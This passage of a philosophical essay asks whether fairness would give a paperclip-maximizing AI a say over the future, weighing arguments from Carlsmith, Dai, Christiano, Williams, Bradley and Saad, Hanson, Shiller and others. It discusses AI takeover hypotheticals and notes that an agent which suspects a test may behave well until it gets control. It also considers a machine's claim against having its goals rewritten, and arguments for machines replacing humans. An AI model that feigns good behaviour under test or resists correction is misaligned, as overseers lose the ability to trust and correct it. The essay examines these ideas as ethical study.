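To show the difference, Carlsmith adapts a thought experiment that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Lex finds himself in an alien civilization and has to decide whether to take it over. In Yudkowsky's version, the aliens have wars or something like factory farms, which makes a takeover tempting. Carlsmith replaces them with peaceful paperclippers, who don't suffer, aren't very happy, and spend everything they have on paperclips. Lex likes fun a lot more than paperclips, but Carlsmith thinks Lex should still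 mostly leave them alone. He might escape to another planet, but he shouldn't seize the government and convert the factories to produce fun.

Apart from what they do to their children, the Babyeaters have a far richer civilization than the paperclippers. Yet humans have a strong reason to interfere with the Babyeaters and much less reason to interfere with the paperclippers. If we judged only by which world is better, humans should rescue the children if their suffering makes the Babyeaters' world worse overall, but Lex should also convert the factories, since a world with more fun in it would be better too. If Carlsmith is right about Lex, a cosmopolitan can consistently consider paperclips worthless and still leave the paperclippers alone.

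Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled, suggested that humans and Babyeaters could make a truce in which humans would object to the abuse of human children but not of Babyeater children. This might well prevent a war, but it would protect each species from the other's interference without protecting individuals from their own species.

These limits treat the machine much as they treat a person. The killing maximizer loses its protection because of what it does, while a law-abiding one stays protected as long as it harms nobody, including any conscious digital minds it might put to work in its factories. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, pointed out in the comments that a liberal future becomes harder to imagine if people can create sentient minds privately on a home computer. Neighbours might then reasonably ask to inspect one another's computers as well as the maximizer's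 warehouse.

It is less clear whether tolerance extends to the unconscious maximizer. Carlsmith imagines aliens who care only about "schmonscious" beings, whose introspection works in some precise way that ours doesn't. We would want such aliens to tolerate us anyway. He also thinks that boundaries exist partly to help agents cooperate, which they can do without being conscious. He therefore needs another reason to deny thermostats a vote, and he tentatively suggests agency, cognitive sophistication, and whether something would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. The maximizer clearly has the first two.

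Paradiddle, a commenter, noticed that Carlsmith could be making any of three claims: that we may be wrong about which machines are conscious, that consciousness may be the wrong test, or that consciousness may not be real at all. Doubt about which machines are conscious can't help the unconscious maximizer, because we have stipulated that it has no experiences. If consciousness isn't real, the machine lacks nothing that humans have, but few people will believe that their own experience of pain isn't real. The story about aliens gives some support to the claim that consciousness is the wrong test, but not much, because humans could tell the aliens that being kicked hurts, and an honest unconscious machine couldn't say that.

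### Gaps in the fence

The most sustained objection to boundaries in the comments on Carlsmith's essay also came from tailcalled. Parents override children's wishes when they tell them what to eat, make them go to school and have them vaccinated, but abuse overrides a child's wishes too. People distinguish these cases by how much harm they do, not by a boundary, and they disagree bitterly about what counts as harm. Property is no clearer, since a tall building takes sunlight from the houses next door, and treating every loss of sunlight as a trespass would make dense housing very hard to build.

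Carlsmith grants much of this. He says that his ethic isn't a neutral arbiter and that drawing the lines probably requires some specifically human values. The Babyeaters would certainly draw them elsewhere. Still, people face the same difficulty with one another every day. Another commenter, xpym, defended liberalism as the best way known to deal with such conflicts short of war. tailcalled suggested negotiating until each side got as much of what it wanted as possible, but negotiation would bring back the problems of bargaining, including the advantage it gives the stronger side.

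Tailcalled also objects that agents could exploit the boundaries, which is a more serious problem with a maximizer. An agent that obeys a list of prohibitions only because it has to will look for the most profitable thing the list doesn't mention. Suppose the law forbids the machine to take its neighbour's steel. It might pile its paperclips high enough to block the sun from his solar panels, and then buy his house cheaply. One of Carlsmith's kind hobbyists would move the pile when he complained. According to tailcalled, a society that rushed to defend every boundary would also encourage people to call anything they liked a violation, and an agent could multiply its claims by copying itself, as it could with votes.

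A ruthless property developer might try most of these tricks too, so they are a better argument for flexible laws and good courts than for a rule against machines. But courts are slow, and a very capable maximizer might find new loopholes faster than legislators could close them.

Slimepriestess, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, objected that paperclips, like tyres and bank statements, make alien values look worthless before anyone has examined them. Slimepriestess argued that a machine that maximized music would be much easier to live with. Mozart might have dismissed techno as noise, or he might have recognized its makers as fellow musicians. Even paperclips could be interesting if each one was unique and stood for some moment or idea in its collector's life. In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano summarized a similar view, that the example weakens our respect for AIs only because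 it unrealistically assumes they would make something sterile.

This is a reasonable warning about the aliens or AIs that people might actually meet, and Yudkowsky could accept much of it, since he expects to value many things he doesn't yet understand. But it doesn't give us a reason to value the paperclip maximizer's goal, because the maximizer would immediately swap one of its paperclips for two new ones from a shop, unlike a woman whose paperclips stood for moments in her life.

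People who found a warehouse of paperclips might not know which kind of owner it had. It could be a shrine, and people have often been sure that a foreign practice was pointless and later changed their minds. This gives them a reason to leave an unfamiliar neighbour alone, even if they doubt that the neighbour has any right to be left alone. If the paperclips turn out to be pointless, people will have wasted only one warehouse. The mistake would be far worse if the neighbour were about to acquire most of the galaxies, so in that case they would have good reason to find out what the paperclips were for.

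## Is there a fair reason to include all humans and exclude the machine?

Most of the rules that would deny a paperclip maximizer a say over the future would also deny it to some humans. Someone who accepts the inclusion argument but wants to exclude the machine needs a criterion that includes every human, however strange their idealized values, and excludes all three machines (the conscious law-abiding one, the unconscious law-abiding one and the one that kills). The criterion also has to be more than "it isn't human", because any group could defend any boundary by pointing out who is inside it.

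### Keeping the galaxies until we know better

Wei Dai doesn't mention species in his argument for keeping our options open. He imagines that our descendants become extremely competent philosophers, study ethics for millions of years and establish which moral theory is correct. It might be a catastrophe if they then controlled only a small part of the universe because we had given the rest to AIs with different values. If we kept the rest, they could still give some of it to those AIs later.

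Carlsmith replied that the programmers could justify empowering only themselves in the same way, and hypothetical numbers show why his reply works. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that fairness entitles the maximizer to a galaxy, and a 50% chance that we would hand one over after learning that it does. If we give it the galaxy now, there is an 80% chance that we had no duty to. If we wait, there is a 10% chance that it has a valid claim and never gets its galaxy. Now suppose the claimant is a human with unusual values, and we are 95% sure that her claim is valid. Giving her the galaxy now has a 5% chance of being unnecessary, while waiting has a 47.5% chance of wrongly denying it to her. Waiting seems wise with the maximizer and unfair to the human only because we started out more confident in the human's claim, and Dai's argument doesn't explain why we should be.

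Keeping control of everything while we think can itself be wrong. In a note to his essay, Carlsmith imagines that your mother is drowning, and you can either save her or ask a genie what to do. If you ask the genie, it may tell you that you should have saved her, but by then she has drowned. Similarly, people who take over the world to find out whether they should have may learn that they should not have.

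A maximizer would lose less by waiting than most people would, since it values a paperclip made in a million years as much as one made today. That is a reason to serve humans first, at least where they want things within their own lifetimes. It doesn't justify giving the machine nothing, and humans can usually wait for what they want from distant galaxies too.

A commenter called mishka asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to discover the right moral theory. Dai replied that humans have a history of philosophical progress, while AIs, as of 2024, seemed better suited to advancing technology than philosophy. He added that morality might be partly subjective, in which case AIs would reach different conclusions however well they reasoned, and we should follow our own. The paperclip maximizer is an easier case than the AIs they were discussing because, even if it were a brilliant philosopher,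 it would study ethics only in exchange for steel and would never act on what it found. Denying it most galaxies therefore protects the search for the right theory, but so does denying them to a human who has finished reflecting and will never change his mind.

### What else is different about the programmers?

Dai also thought programmers who empower only themselves are worse than humans who empower only humanity partly because the programmers would provoke a fight. Other people wouldn't trust a small group to resist corruption, to reflect properly on its values, or to share power at the end even if it reflected properly. This is true, but it is Yudkowsky's peacekeeping reason again, and its strength depends on whether those excluded can fight. It applies to a powerful maximizer, which would have excellent grounds for distrusting humans who promised to consider its claim later, but it may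 not apply to a small forest tribe that never hears about the project.

Dai also argues that individuals and small groups who try to solve morality by themselves have a poor record, because they easily become overconfident or get stuck in dead ends. He thinks humanity as a whole is arguably the only group we have seen make sustained philosophical progress. Tamsin Leake replied that the programmers needn't work alone. Once the AI was extrapolating their wishes, they could defer to other people or to a better procedure they designed. Dai doubted that they would still want to, since many apparently idealistic people in history have refused to give up power once they had it. If the programmers were sure they would defer to others later, they might as well do so at the start.

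Dai's argument seems stronger, and it does distinguish the maximizer from most humans, because the maximizer isn't trying to find out what is right. (It could still usefully criticize other people's arguments, but it wouldn't need a vote to do that.) But this is a reason to include a large and varied group, not everyone. Leaving out one hermit, all infants, or everyone with advanced dementia would hardly damage humanity's collective wisdom.

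Finally, Dai distinguishes between leaving people the power they have and giving new power to AIs. We usually think it worse to seize a neighbour's field than to refuse to give him ours. But an equal vote for everyone would take a great deal of power from presidents and investors and give a political prisoner far more than she has ever had. Dai accepted that his considerations might not support equal weight for every human, and said that he might disagree with Yudkowsky about that. His position is consistent, but it gives the prisoner no claim to an equal say. It's also unclear what power anyone now has over galaxies that nobody has reached. A vote on how to use them would give new power to every voter, human or not.

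### The people behind the project

Arbital's case for leaving out cows was that they aren't sponsoring the project and won't resent exclusion. A capable maximizer could sponsor a project or retaliate, so this argument seemed to favour including it. Some defenders of CEV have put forward a more careful version in online discussions. They say that the extrapolation base was only ever a list of those who must cooperate for the project to succeed, not of everyone who matters morally, and that everyone else is protected by the people who care about them.

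On this view, "each living human counts once" is attractive because it is simple. People can remember it and check whether the programmers have followed it. Once somebody makes a controversial addition, such as cows or a maximizer, others will want to add their god, their ancestors, the trees or the unborn. Nobody will agree on the final list, and the strongest party will then do as it likes.

This is a good practical reason to resist amendments. It also explains why the list includes infants and remote tribes, whose cooperation nobody needs, since singling them out for exclusion would undermine the rule. Critics reply that in a real bargain, heads of state and the staff of AI companies would demand much more than one vote each, and might get it.

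Whatever form the bargain took, simplicity would favour humans only as long as they did nearly all the work and held nearly all the power. If machines ran the factories and the power stations, another simple rule might replace "every living human" as the obvious one. An obvious rule can also be unjust. In 1800 many politicians would have found it natural to give the vote to men with property and thought including women a needless complication, but the women still had a legitimate complaint.

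Perhaps resentment offers a better reason to include all humans and exclude the machine. If resentment means a sense of having been wronged, and not just a motive to retaliate, the maximizer may be incapable of it. But a newborn is incapable of it too. One could answer that the newborn will grow up and may feel resentment later, but some newborns will die too young for that.

### Minds that evolved

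In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, Roger Dearnaley defends giving evolved organisms a privileged role in ethics. He argues that our sense of fairness evolved because it helped our ancestors deal with creatures like themselves, who had interests of their own and might become allies or enemies. He thinks that applying it to something people have built is a category error. The makers of an AI decide what it will want, and if they do their job well, it will want what they want and nothing for itself. Such a machine would have no use for its own share of the future.

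Dearnaley's privilege for evolved minds extends beyond humans. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he says that a civilization should put some value on giving paperclips to humans who like them, and alien paperclips to allied aliens who like those, if this doesn't greatly harm anyone else. The proposal therefore draws the line well without naming the human species, since every human has an evolved mind and the maximizer presumably doesn't.

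The evolutionary explanation is weaker as a reason, because a feeling's origin doesn't settle what we should feel it towards. Parental love evolved because it helped people pass on their genes, but a couple who love their adopted daughter aren't making a mistake. Feeding a doll is a mistake because the doll can't eat or be hungry, not because it came from a factory.

The claim that a well-made AI won't want a share also doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, which wants as much of the universe as it can get. Its makers either failed or deliberately gave it a goal of its own. The claim may well be true of an AI that wants only what its makers want.

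The difficulty is clearer in cases that separate an agent's origin from its nature. Suppose that engineers write a human genome from scratch, and the girl who grows from it has tastes and loyalties that natural selection never produced. Nobody would take away her vote. Now suppose that another team breeds machines in a simulated world, where they compete and copy themselves with small variations until the survivors care only about paperclips. An evolved maximizer of this kind might think and behave exactly like one that a programmer wrote. Dearnaley's rule would seem to favour the evolved machine over the programmed one, although neither chose its origin and both want the same thing. Anyone who accepts Shulman and Bostrom's principle that the way a being came into existence doesn't affect its moral status will reject this.

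Dearnaley also has the practical worry that agents who can copy themselves at will could swamp everyone else. But human minds running on computers could do the same, as Dr. Evil did. Rules about copying can deal with both, and we can apply them without knowing whether an agent evolved.

### Loyalty to humanity

Perhaps there is nothing wrong with appealing to species. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this view in his posthumous 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that people can favour humans without believing that humans are important from the point of view of the universe, which he thought had no point of view. In his view, humans are important to humans, and they start from that standpoint when they deliberate about what to do. "She's a human being" can therefore be a reason to help someone, without any further fact about her intelligence or capacity to suffer.

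Williams thought that this set it apart from racism. Racists have typically felt obliged to add something about the supposed stupidity or wickedness of the people they exclude, and what they add is false. (Some racists have been quite content to say "he isn't one of us", so the contrast is less sharp than Williams needs.)

Williams illustrated the force of species loyalty by imagining that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens land on Earth and conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Some humans might examine the aliens' reasoning, find nothing wrong with it and offer to help. Williams thought the rest of us could properly ask those people which side they were on.

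Loyalty of this kind includes every human, even those with no capacity for justice, whom Rawls struggled to fit into his theory. It also excludes all three machines. It openly appeals to species, and Williams would say we have no reason to be embarrassed about that.

His example is about survival, however, and only the killing maximizer resembles his aliens. A mother may fight off a man who attacks her son, and nobody expects her to be impartial. But she may not use her position on the school board to give her son another child's scholarship. When the law-abiding maximizer asks for a share of unclaimed galaxies, it is more like the other child than the attacker. Loyalty may still allow humans to favour one another to some extent, as it allows the mother to spend her own money on her son.

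A band of maximizers (or of aliens with a stronger sense of kinship than maximizers have) could also use Williams's argument from loyalty to conclude that they should support their own kind. By his standard, they and the humans would both be right. That may accurately describe how conflicts between species would go. But someone who asks what would be *fair* between two groups wants an answer that doesn't depend on which group is asking, and Williams doesn't offer one. He would probably reply that no such answer exists. A defender of the inclusion argument who borrows that reply has to explain why a programmer can't use the same reasoning to favor his own nation or church.

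Shelly Kagan, who told the story of the robot and its mother, argues in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016) that Peter Singer was too quick to dismiss speciesism as a prejudice. Someone who thinks carefully and still finds it obvious that human interests count for more isn't necessarily biased. Singer's own view also ultimately rests on an intuition, that sentience is what gives a being interests that matter.

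But Kagan doubts that many people are speciesists. Hardly anyone believes that Superman's pain would matter less than a human's just because he comes from Krypton. Kagan suggests that most people care instead about whether someone is a person, meaning a rational and self-aware being with plans and a sense of its own future. Some humans will never be persons in this sense because of severe brain damage, but Kagan thinks it may matter that they *could* have been persons, which is not true of a cow.

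This principle includes nearly all humans, although it's hard to say whether someone could have been a person if their disability is genetic. But it gives no reason to exclude the machine. A maximizer that knows what it is and has plans for the next billion years seems as much a person as Superman, at least if it's conscious. General Zod, a Kryptonian villain who wants to rule the Earth, is a better comparison, because Superman's kindness may influence what people say about him. We would want Zod in prison, but we wouldn't think it acceptable to torture him just because he was born on another planet. If Kagan is right about what people believe, most of those who say that only humans count would give up that view if they met an alien who was a person.

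### Would it have done the same for us?

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked which AIs we should be willing to leave in charge of the universe if it proved too hard to build one that does what humans want. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of a suitably obedient AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He didn't think the paperclip maximizer was a good successor. He also warned against confusing concern for an AI's welfare with approval of whatever it chooses to do.

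Christiano was attracted to the golden rule and developed it with a thought experiment that he admitted was insane. In it, we simulate evolution on very fast computers until it produces a civilization almost as advanced as ours, then show its members the real world and let them run it. If every civilization in the universe did this instead of risking extinction, they would in effect be exchanging planets, and all of them would be safer. But a selfish civilization could cheat by keeping its own planet and accepting another's as well. Christiano would therefore watch how the simulated people behave when they face the same choice, and would have us hand over control only if they would have handed it over to strangers like us.

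One could adapt this into a test for the extrapolation base, giving a say to those who would have given us one if they had been in our place. Unlike the reciprocity in Hobbesian bargaining, this test doesn't depend on whether the other party can hurt us, so a weak maximizer and a strong one would get the same result. It also seems fair to the machine, since we would be judging it by a standard we were ready to meet ourselves.

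An ordinary maximizer would fail the test, because it would have turned us into wire if it had reached the galaxies first. But Dennis would also fail, because he would take the whole world if he could, and Yudkowsky includes him. Infants have no settled disposition towards strangers, so the test gives no result for them unless we guess how they will turn out.

More surprisingly, some maximizers might pass. Suppose that a coin toss in the distant past decided whether humans or a maximizer would come to control the galaxies. Before the toss, the two sides consider a pact. If humans win, they will give the machine 20% of everything. If the machine wins, it will give humans 10%. Without the pact, the maximizer can expect half the galaxies on average. With it, the maximizer can expect

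0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

Humans gain as well if, as in the earlier bargaining example, the value of resources to them grows only with their square root. Without the pact their expected value is 0.5, and with it they can expect

0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.1 ≈ 0.61

The two sides never met before the toss, but some decision theorists think a rational agent should act on the policy it would have wanted to adopt beforehand. A maximizer that reasoned this way, and was confident that humans did too, would give humans their 10% after winning. So it would have treated us reasonably well in our place, even though it wouldn't have cared about us at all.

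We could tighten the test by requiring that an agent would have treated us well *for our sake*. That would exclude every strict maximizer, but the test would then be very close to Rawls's requirement of a sense of justice, and humans who lack one would fail it too. It would also be hard to tell who passes because, as Christiano recognized, an agent that suspects a test may behave well until it gets control.

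### A machine that nobody had to make

Divergent humans already exist, and the programmers have to decide how to treat them, whereas a paperclip maximizer will exist only if somebody builds it. This difference looks important, and the sensible course is surely not to build one. If we have a duty not to create the machine, perhaps it has no legitimate complaint when we refuse to share the future with it.

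The duty not to create a conscious maximizer is easy to defend. Apart from the danger, its creator would be making an agent whose wishes nobody intends to satisfy. But a duty not to create someone doesn't usually justify ignoring them once they exist. Suppose a spaceship has just enough food for its hundred passengers, who have all promised not to have children during the voyage. If one couple breaks the promise, the other passengers may be angry with the parents and may even cut their rations, but they can't let the baby starve on the grounds that she shouldn't have been born.

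Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, go further and argue that creating a digital mind can itself wrong that mind. They imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma, a digital mind based on scans of thousands of human brains. To make sure Emma's goals are safe, the company deceives her about whether she is in the real world, erases her memories, rewrites thoughts it dislikes and deletes many of her copies. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs her. One is creating her at all, since it made her for its own purposes and could foresee how it would treat her. Another is disenfranchisement. Emma can't vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord, although other people's decisions shape everything that happens to her.

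OpenMind might plead self-defence. Bradley and Saad answer that Emma poses no immediate threat for much of the process, and that deleting her for what she might do later is like assassinating innocent scientists because someone could misuse their abilities. Even if she is far more dangerous than any scientist, the company made her so, knowing the risk. Carlsmith similarly concedes in a note that describing hostile AIs as aggressors leaves out that humans created them, without enough care and not always for admirable motives.

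This objection is strong against the makers but weaker against everyone else. A neighbour who had no part in building the killing maximizer can defend herself with a clear conscience. Even the makers may presumably stop it if it is about to kill her, just as a man who carelessly let a dangerous dog loose should still help catch it.

OpenMind could also say that Emma has nothing to complain about, because the realistic alternative was not to create her. If her life is good on balance, the company benefited her by creating her. Bradley and Saad reply that benefits don't generally cancel wrongs. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that he couldn't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by saying that he had once helped her get a large pay rise. They add that a good life for one copy of Emma doesn't benefit the copies the company has deleted. The same reply would apply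 to parents who raised a child to be their servant and told her to be grateful for her existence.

A company might try to avoid the problem by creating a mind that wants to be left out. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that longs to dive into the Sun and send back its observations, and feels ecstatic as it dissolves. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would excuse OpenMind. Engineers can't install Emma's values at the start, so they would have to shape them through the treatment that needs excusing. She should also have some opportunity to reconsider those values. Nor would this approach help with a paperclip maximizer that already exists. It wants the galaxies, and its makers could make it content with nothing only by rewriting its goal against its will.

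Emma is a much more sympathetic case than the maximizer. Her mind closely resembles a human one, and Bradley and Saad infer that she has a human being's interest in taking part in politics. The maximizer would value a vote only for the steel it might bring. Most of the other wrongs on their list concern suffering, deception and confinement, which its makers could avoid without giving it any galaxies. Their arguments therefore support a conscious maximizer's standing more than its claim to a large share. They would support much less for a machine we knew to be unconscious. But Bradley and Saad think the company must justify how it treats Emma if there is even a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human's, and people who met a real maximizer might be unable to rule out a chance that large.

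Creation also separates the machine from humans less neatly than it first seemed to. Many people exist because their parents decided to have them, and some of those parents decided badly. The programmers didn't create the divergent humans, but if a single company built the maximizer, the programmers and nearly everyone else alive had no part in creating that either.

The circumstances of creation may affect who should provide for the machine. On the spaceship, it seems fairer to take the baby's food from her parents' rations than from everyone's. Likewise, the makers of a maximizer might have to provide for it out of their own share of the future, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggested that someone who copies himself should share his vote with the copies. Divergent humans would then lose nothing to a machine they never asked for. The arrangement would work badly if the makers had died or gone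 bankrupt. The other passengers would still have to feed the baby if her parents couldn't, and people who hadn't made the machine would have to decide whether they owed it anything themselves.

The table gives the result for each proposed difference.

| Proposed difference | Does it include every human? | Does it exclude every version of the machine? | Does it avoid a bare appeal to species? |
|---|---|---|---|
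| We should wait until we know what is right | Only if we already trust human claims more | Only on the same assumption | Yes |
| Exclusion would provoke a fight | No, some people can't fight | No, a strong machine could | Yes |
| A wide group reasons better about morality | No, it needs many people but not everyone | Yes, since no maximizer is trying to find out what is right | Yes |
| We should leave people the power they have | No, some have almost none | No, a machine might own property | Yes |
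| The project needs human support | Only because a simple rule is easier to agree on | No, if it comes to need the machine's support | Yes |
| Human minds evolved | Yes, unless engineers design a human from scratch | No, someone could breed a maximizer by selection | Yes, but it relies on origin instead |
| Humans owe loyalty to humans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humans are persons, or could have been | Nearly all | No, a conscious maximizer seems to be a person | Yes |
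| It wouldn't have given us a say | No, some humans wouldn't either | No, some maximizers would share as a policy | Yes |
| It exists only because somebody made it | No, parents choose to have children | Yes, but being made doesn't cancel its claims | Yes |

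## If the machine has standing, do humans lose their privileged place?

Nobody has yet proposed a difference that includes every human, excludes every version of the machine and avoids a bare appeal to species. Someone who accepts this may fear a much larger conclusion, that human values have no better title to the future than a wish for paperclips. The argument for it runs like this:

1. Fairness requires giving divergent humans a say because they have standing, whatever we think of their goals.
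2. At least one version of the paperclip maximizer has standing for the same reasons.
3. If an agent has standing, its values have as good a title to shape the future as anyone else's.
4. So the maximizer's values have as good a title as human values.
5. Human privilege is the claim that human values are entitled to shape the future in a way that a paperclip maximizer's are not. So human privilege is false.

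Many people would reject premise (2). If it is true of the conscious law-abiding maximizer, the argument depends on premise (3), which sounds plausible mainly because "title" can mean several things.

### What standing brings with it

Maria's standing obliged the council to read her application for the spare room, but it didn't settle how much she counted against the choir or make stamps matter more. Likewise, the machine's standing would oblige us to consider its claims without settling how much it counted against humans. Even if it had one full vote on the future, that wouldn't make paperclips any less pointless.

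A person can even grant others standing but no power at all. Carlsmith describes someone who trusts nobody else with the future, but to whom other agents might still matter as patients, meaning beings whose welfare counts. This attitude is unappealing but coherent, contrary to what premise (3) implies.

A defender of the argument can appeal to consistency. CEV gives every human equal weight, including a man who wants unbelievers tortured forever. If his awful goal doesn't reduce his weight, a machine's pointless goal can't reduce its weight either. This argument is better than the original, and it seems to succeed against anyone who gives humans equal weight *because* they have standing.

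But it establishes less than step (4). With one vote each, ten billion humans would still decide nearly everything, and they could go on thinking that paperclips are worthless. They would no longer be assured of keeping that control, though, because it would depend on their remaining the majority.

### Fairness by human lights

Humans might also keep a privileged place as the ones who decide what is fair. If the machine gets a galaxy, it will be because humans care about fairness and applied their own standard of it, which a maximizer in their position wouldn't have done.

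Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Bedrock of Fairness*, tells of three people who come across a blueberry pie in a forest. Yancy proposes a third each. Zaire is hungry and thinks a fair division is half for him and a quarter for each of the others. Xannon suggests settling the dispute fairly, by giving equal weight to everyone's opinion of what is fair. Two of them favour thirds and one favours half for Zaire, so Zaire would get

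(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) / 3 = 7/18

which is a little more than a third. Yancy objects that this rewards Zaire for being selfish.

The reward grows with the demand. Yudkowsky went back to the pie in *By Which It May Be Judged*, and there Zaire wants all of it. Xannon's method would then give him

(1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 3 = 5/9

A paperclip maximizer is in this Zaire's position whenever there is something to divide. Peiter, a reader of the dialogue, noticed that the others could protect themselves by copying Zaire. If all three claim the whole pie, the average is a third each, but only because Xannon and Yancy have stopped giving their honest opinions.

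Yancy thinks fairness is an equal division, and that whether Zaire accepts this is a separate question. Yudkowsky agrees without hesitation that a third of the pie each is fair. In the comments, he explained that he was addressing people who hear about plans for a "friendly" AI and ask "Friendly to who?" They suspect that whoever defines "friendly" will get the pie.

On Yancy's approach, the machine would get a share but no say in what "fair" means. The judge would give up any privilege in the division but keep the privilege of deciding what counts as fair, which may be harmless. Suppose a man and his sister dispute an inheritance in a country whose law gives them equal halves, while the law of the country where he lives would give him everything. The court applies its own law and awards him half. He can complain that the court ignored his country's law, but hardly that it favoured his sister.

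The judge also may not do whatever suits her. Yancy imagines a society that teaches everyone that men should get twice as much pie as women. No one there would object to an unequal split, but Yancy says it would still be unfair. If that is right, a unanimous agreement among ten billion humans to leave the machine with nothing wouldn't make that outcome fair. In *No License To Be Human*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky similarly denied that things are right because humans approve of them. In his view, we should save a drowning child for the child's sake, and the fact that saving children is very human gives us no further reason to do it.

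The judge's privilege doesn't belong to humans as a group. Zaire is human, and Yancy gives him no more say over what fairness means than she would give a machine. A human with an unusual theory of fairness would also get a share determined by someone else's theory.

Yancy's rule, "Divide it by the number of claimants", is weak because it doesn't specify whom to count, which is what people dispute about the machine. A commenter called Dynamically_Linked asked what would happen if Zaire had brought his dog and claimed an equal share for it. Another, TGGP, asked why the three shouldn't divide the pie among their cells. A judge who gave up her privilege in the division could quietly recover it when she drew up the list of claimants. Her standard for who counts must therefore be able to go against her own side, as Yancy's rule about shares can.

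Some readers doubted that fairness starts from equal division. A commenter named taryneast asked whether it would be fair to give everybody on Earth the same amount of insulin. If fairness depends on need, the machine's claim is much weaker, because a diabetic without insulin dies, while a paperclip maximizer without a galaxy makes fewer paperclips. But hardly any human needs a galaxy either. Dividing resources by need would feed everyone but wouldn't settle how to divide most of the universe, which the inclusion argument was supposed to do.

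(Another commenter, Constant, complained that a fresh pie must have a baker nearby, who has a better claim than any of the three. Yudkowsky's later version rules this out by having the pie appear from nowhere in unclaimed territory. The story suits galaxies better than it ever suited pies.)

How much privilege the judge keeps depends on what fairness is. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. On their view, humans discovered fairness much as they discovered arithmetic, and the judge's only privilege is being able to apply it. Anti-realists hold that there are no moral facts beyond people's attitudes. On their view, the judge uses her standard because it is hers and she is in charge, and a maximizer in her position would use its own without making any mistake. The machine's share would then last only as long as humans cared about fairness. Yudkowsky's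 position combines elements of both. He takes "right" to name a fixed standard, so killing wouldn't become right if everyone took a pill that made them approve of it. Yet he doesn't think any argument could make a maximizer care about that standard.

### Handing over to successors

Other people accept that humans have no special title to the future and don't think this is regrettable. The economist Robin Hanson has long criticized the way people discuss dangerous AI. As Carlsmith reports it, Hanson thinks they treat AIs as outsiders and seek too much control over the values that will steer the future. Hanson argues that they don't trust AIs with the future because the AIs' values will differ from ours, but by default future humans' values will too.

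In 2008 exchanges later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson described our heritage as a growing stock of innovations, from the design of cells to the habits of industrial economies. He expected beliefs and values to keep changing as it grew. On this view, a civilization of machines could be our heirs roughly as we are the heirs of medieval farmers. A monk from the year 1000 would be appalled by the secular life of a modern city, but few people think he would have been entitled to prevent it.

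This is a strong objection to fixing today's values in place forever. It does little to support the paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer that ruled the future would control the future's values more tightly than any monk hoped to. Those values would never change, and no later generation would question them. The maximizer would also discard most of what humans had passed on, keeping useful knowledge such as metallurgy but not music. Someone who shares Hanson's dislike of control has a reason to keep any single agent, including the maximizer, from taking everything. A maximizer confined to its own galaxy is less of a problem, and Hanson's comparison may help explain why people shouldn't be horrified merely because a neighbour's values are strange.

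Derek Shiller, a philosopher, defends a more drastic position in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from the principle that if we can give later generations a much better world at a fairly small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He thinks we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose, and could then give them much better lives than humans have. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to them.

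Shiller gives up human privilege completely, but his argument doesn't rest on fairness, and it applies to the paperclip maximizer as much as to us. If we ought to make way for beings with better lives, so should the maximizer, because a galaxy full of paperclips has little room for good lives.

Replacement also conflicts with the inclusion argument. Many living people want humanity to continue, and nobody could engineer its extinction over their objections and still claim to include them. If everyone freely decided to have no more children, the conflict would disappear, but then Shiller's conclusion would depend on their consent as well as on the replacements' better lives.

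Yudkowsky once held an even more self-effacing view. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he recalls being convinced in 1999 that he knew nothing about morality. For all he knew, it might require exterminating humanity, and if it did, he saw no virtue in opposing it. He now thinks he was badly mistaken about what morality is. He cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that someone who believes beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers. Similarly, someone who sincerely thinks morality might turn out to be anything, with no connection to children's lives or happiness, is probably no longer thinking about morality.

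The younger Yudkowsky was not unusual. In *The Meaning of Right* he suspects that some of his readers can imagine human life having no value, or negative value. This is a particular worry for realists, because if moral truth doesn't depend on us, it might not give us a special place. A realist convinced by Shiller would have to regard her attachment to humanity as a temptation to resist. Davidson's point that a moral theory can't be wildly wrong about every familiar case and still be a theory of morality limits the worry, but it doesn't rule out Shiller's theory, which begins from the ordinary thought that we should leave our successors a better world.

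An anti-realist can say that she cares about humans and would like there to be more of them. She makes no mistake in this, and Shiller's argument gives her no reason to change her view unless she also cares impartially about how good lives are. But she can't say that Hanson or Shiller is mistaken, either, if they would rather see machines replace humans.

### Running the argument backwards

A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion can be used against its premises. Many readers will feel surer that a paperclip maximizer should have no say over the galaxies than they ever were about why humans should. They can reason as follows:

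1. If fairness is what entitles divergent humans to a say, it entitles the maximizer to one too.
2. It is absurd that the maximizer should have a say.
3. So fairness was never what entitled divergent humans to a say.

The plausibility of premise (2), that including the machine is absurd, depends on what the machine would get. Giving it half the galaxies sounds absurd, and so does letting the killing maximizer vote while it is still killing people. But giving a conscious, law-abiding machine one vote in ten billion is odd, not absurd. The reversed argument is therefore strongest against giving the machine an equal share of the universe and weakest against giving it bare standing.

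Anyone who accepts its conclusion has to find another reason for including humans. The usual candidates are kinship, likely agreement and prudence, and one case shows the drawback of each. Imagine a woman called Inés who is poor, lives alone and has no influence over anyone. She believes that the distant galaxies should stay empty forever, because life always brings suffering. She has reflected on this for years and wouldn't change her mind even if she knew everything. The inclusion argument implies that she should still have a say.

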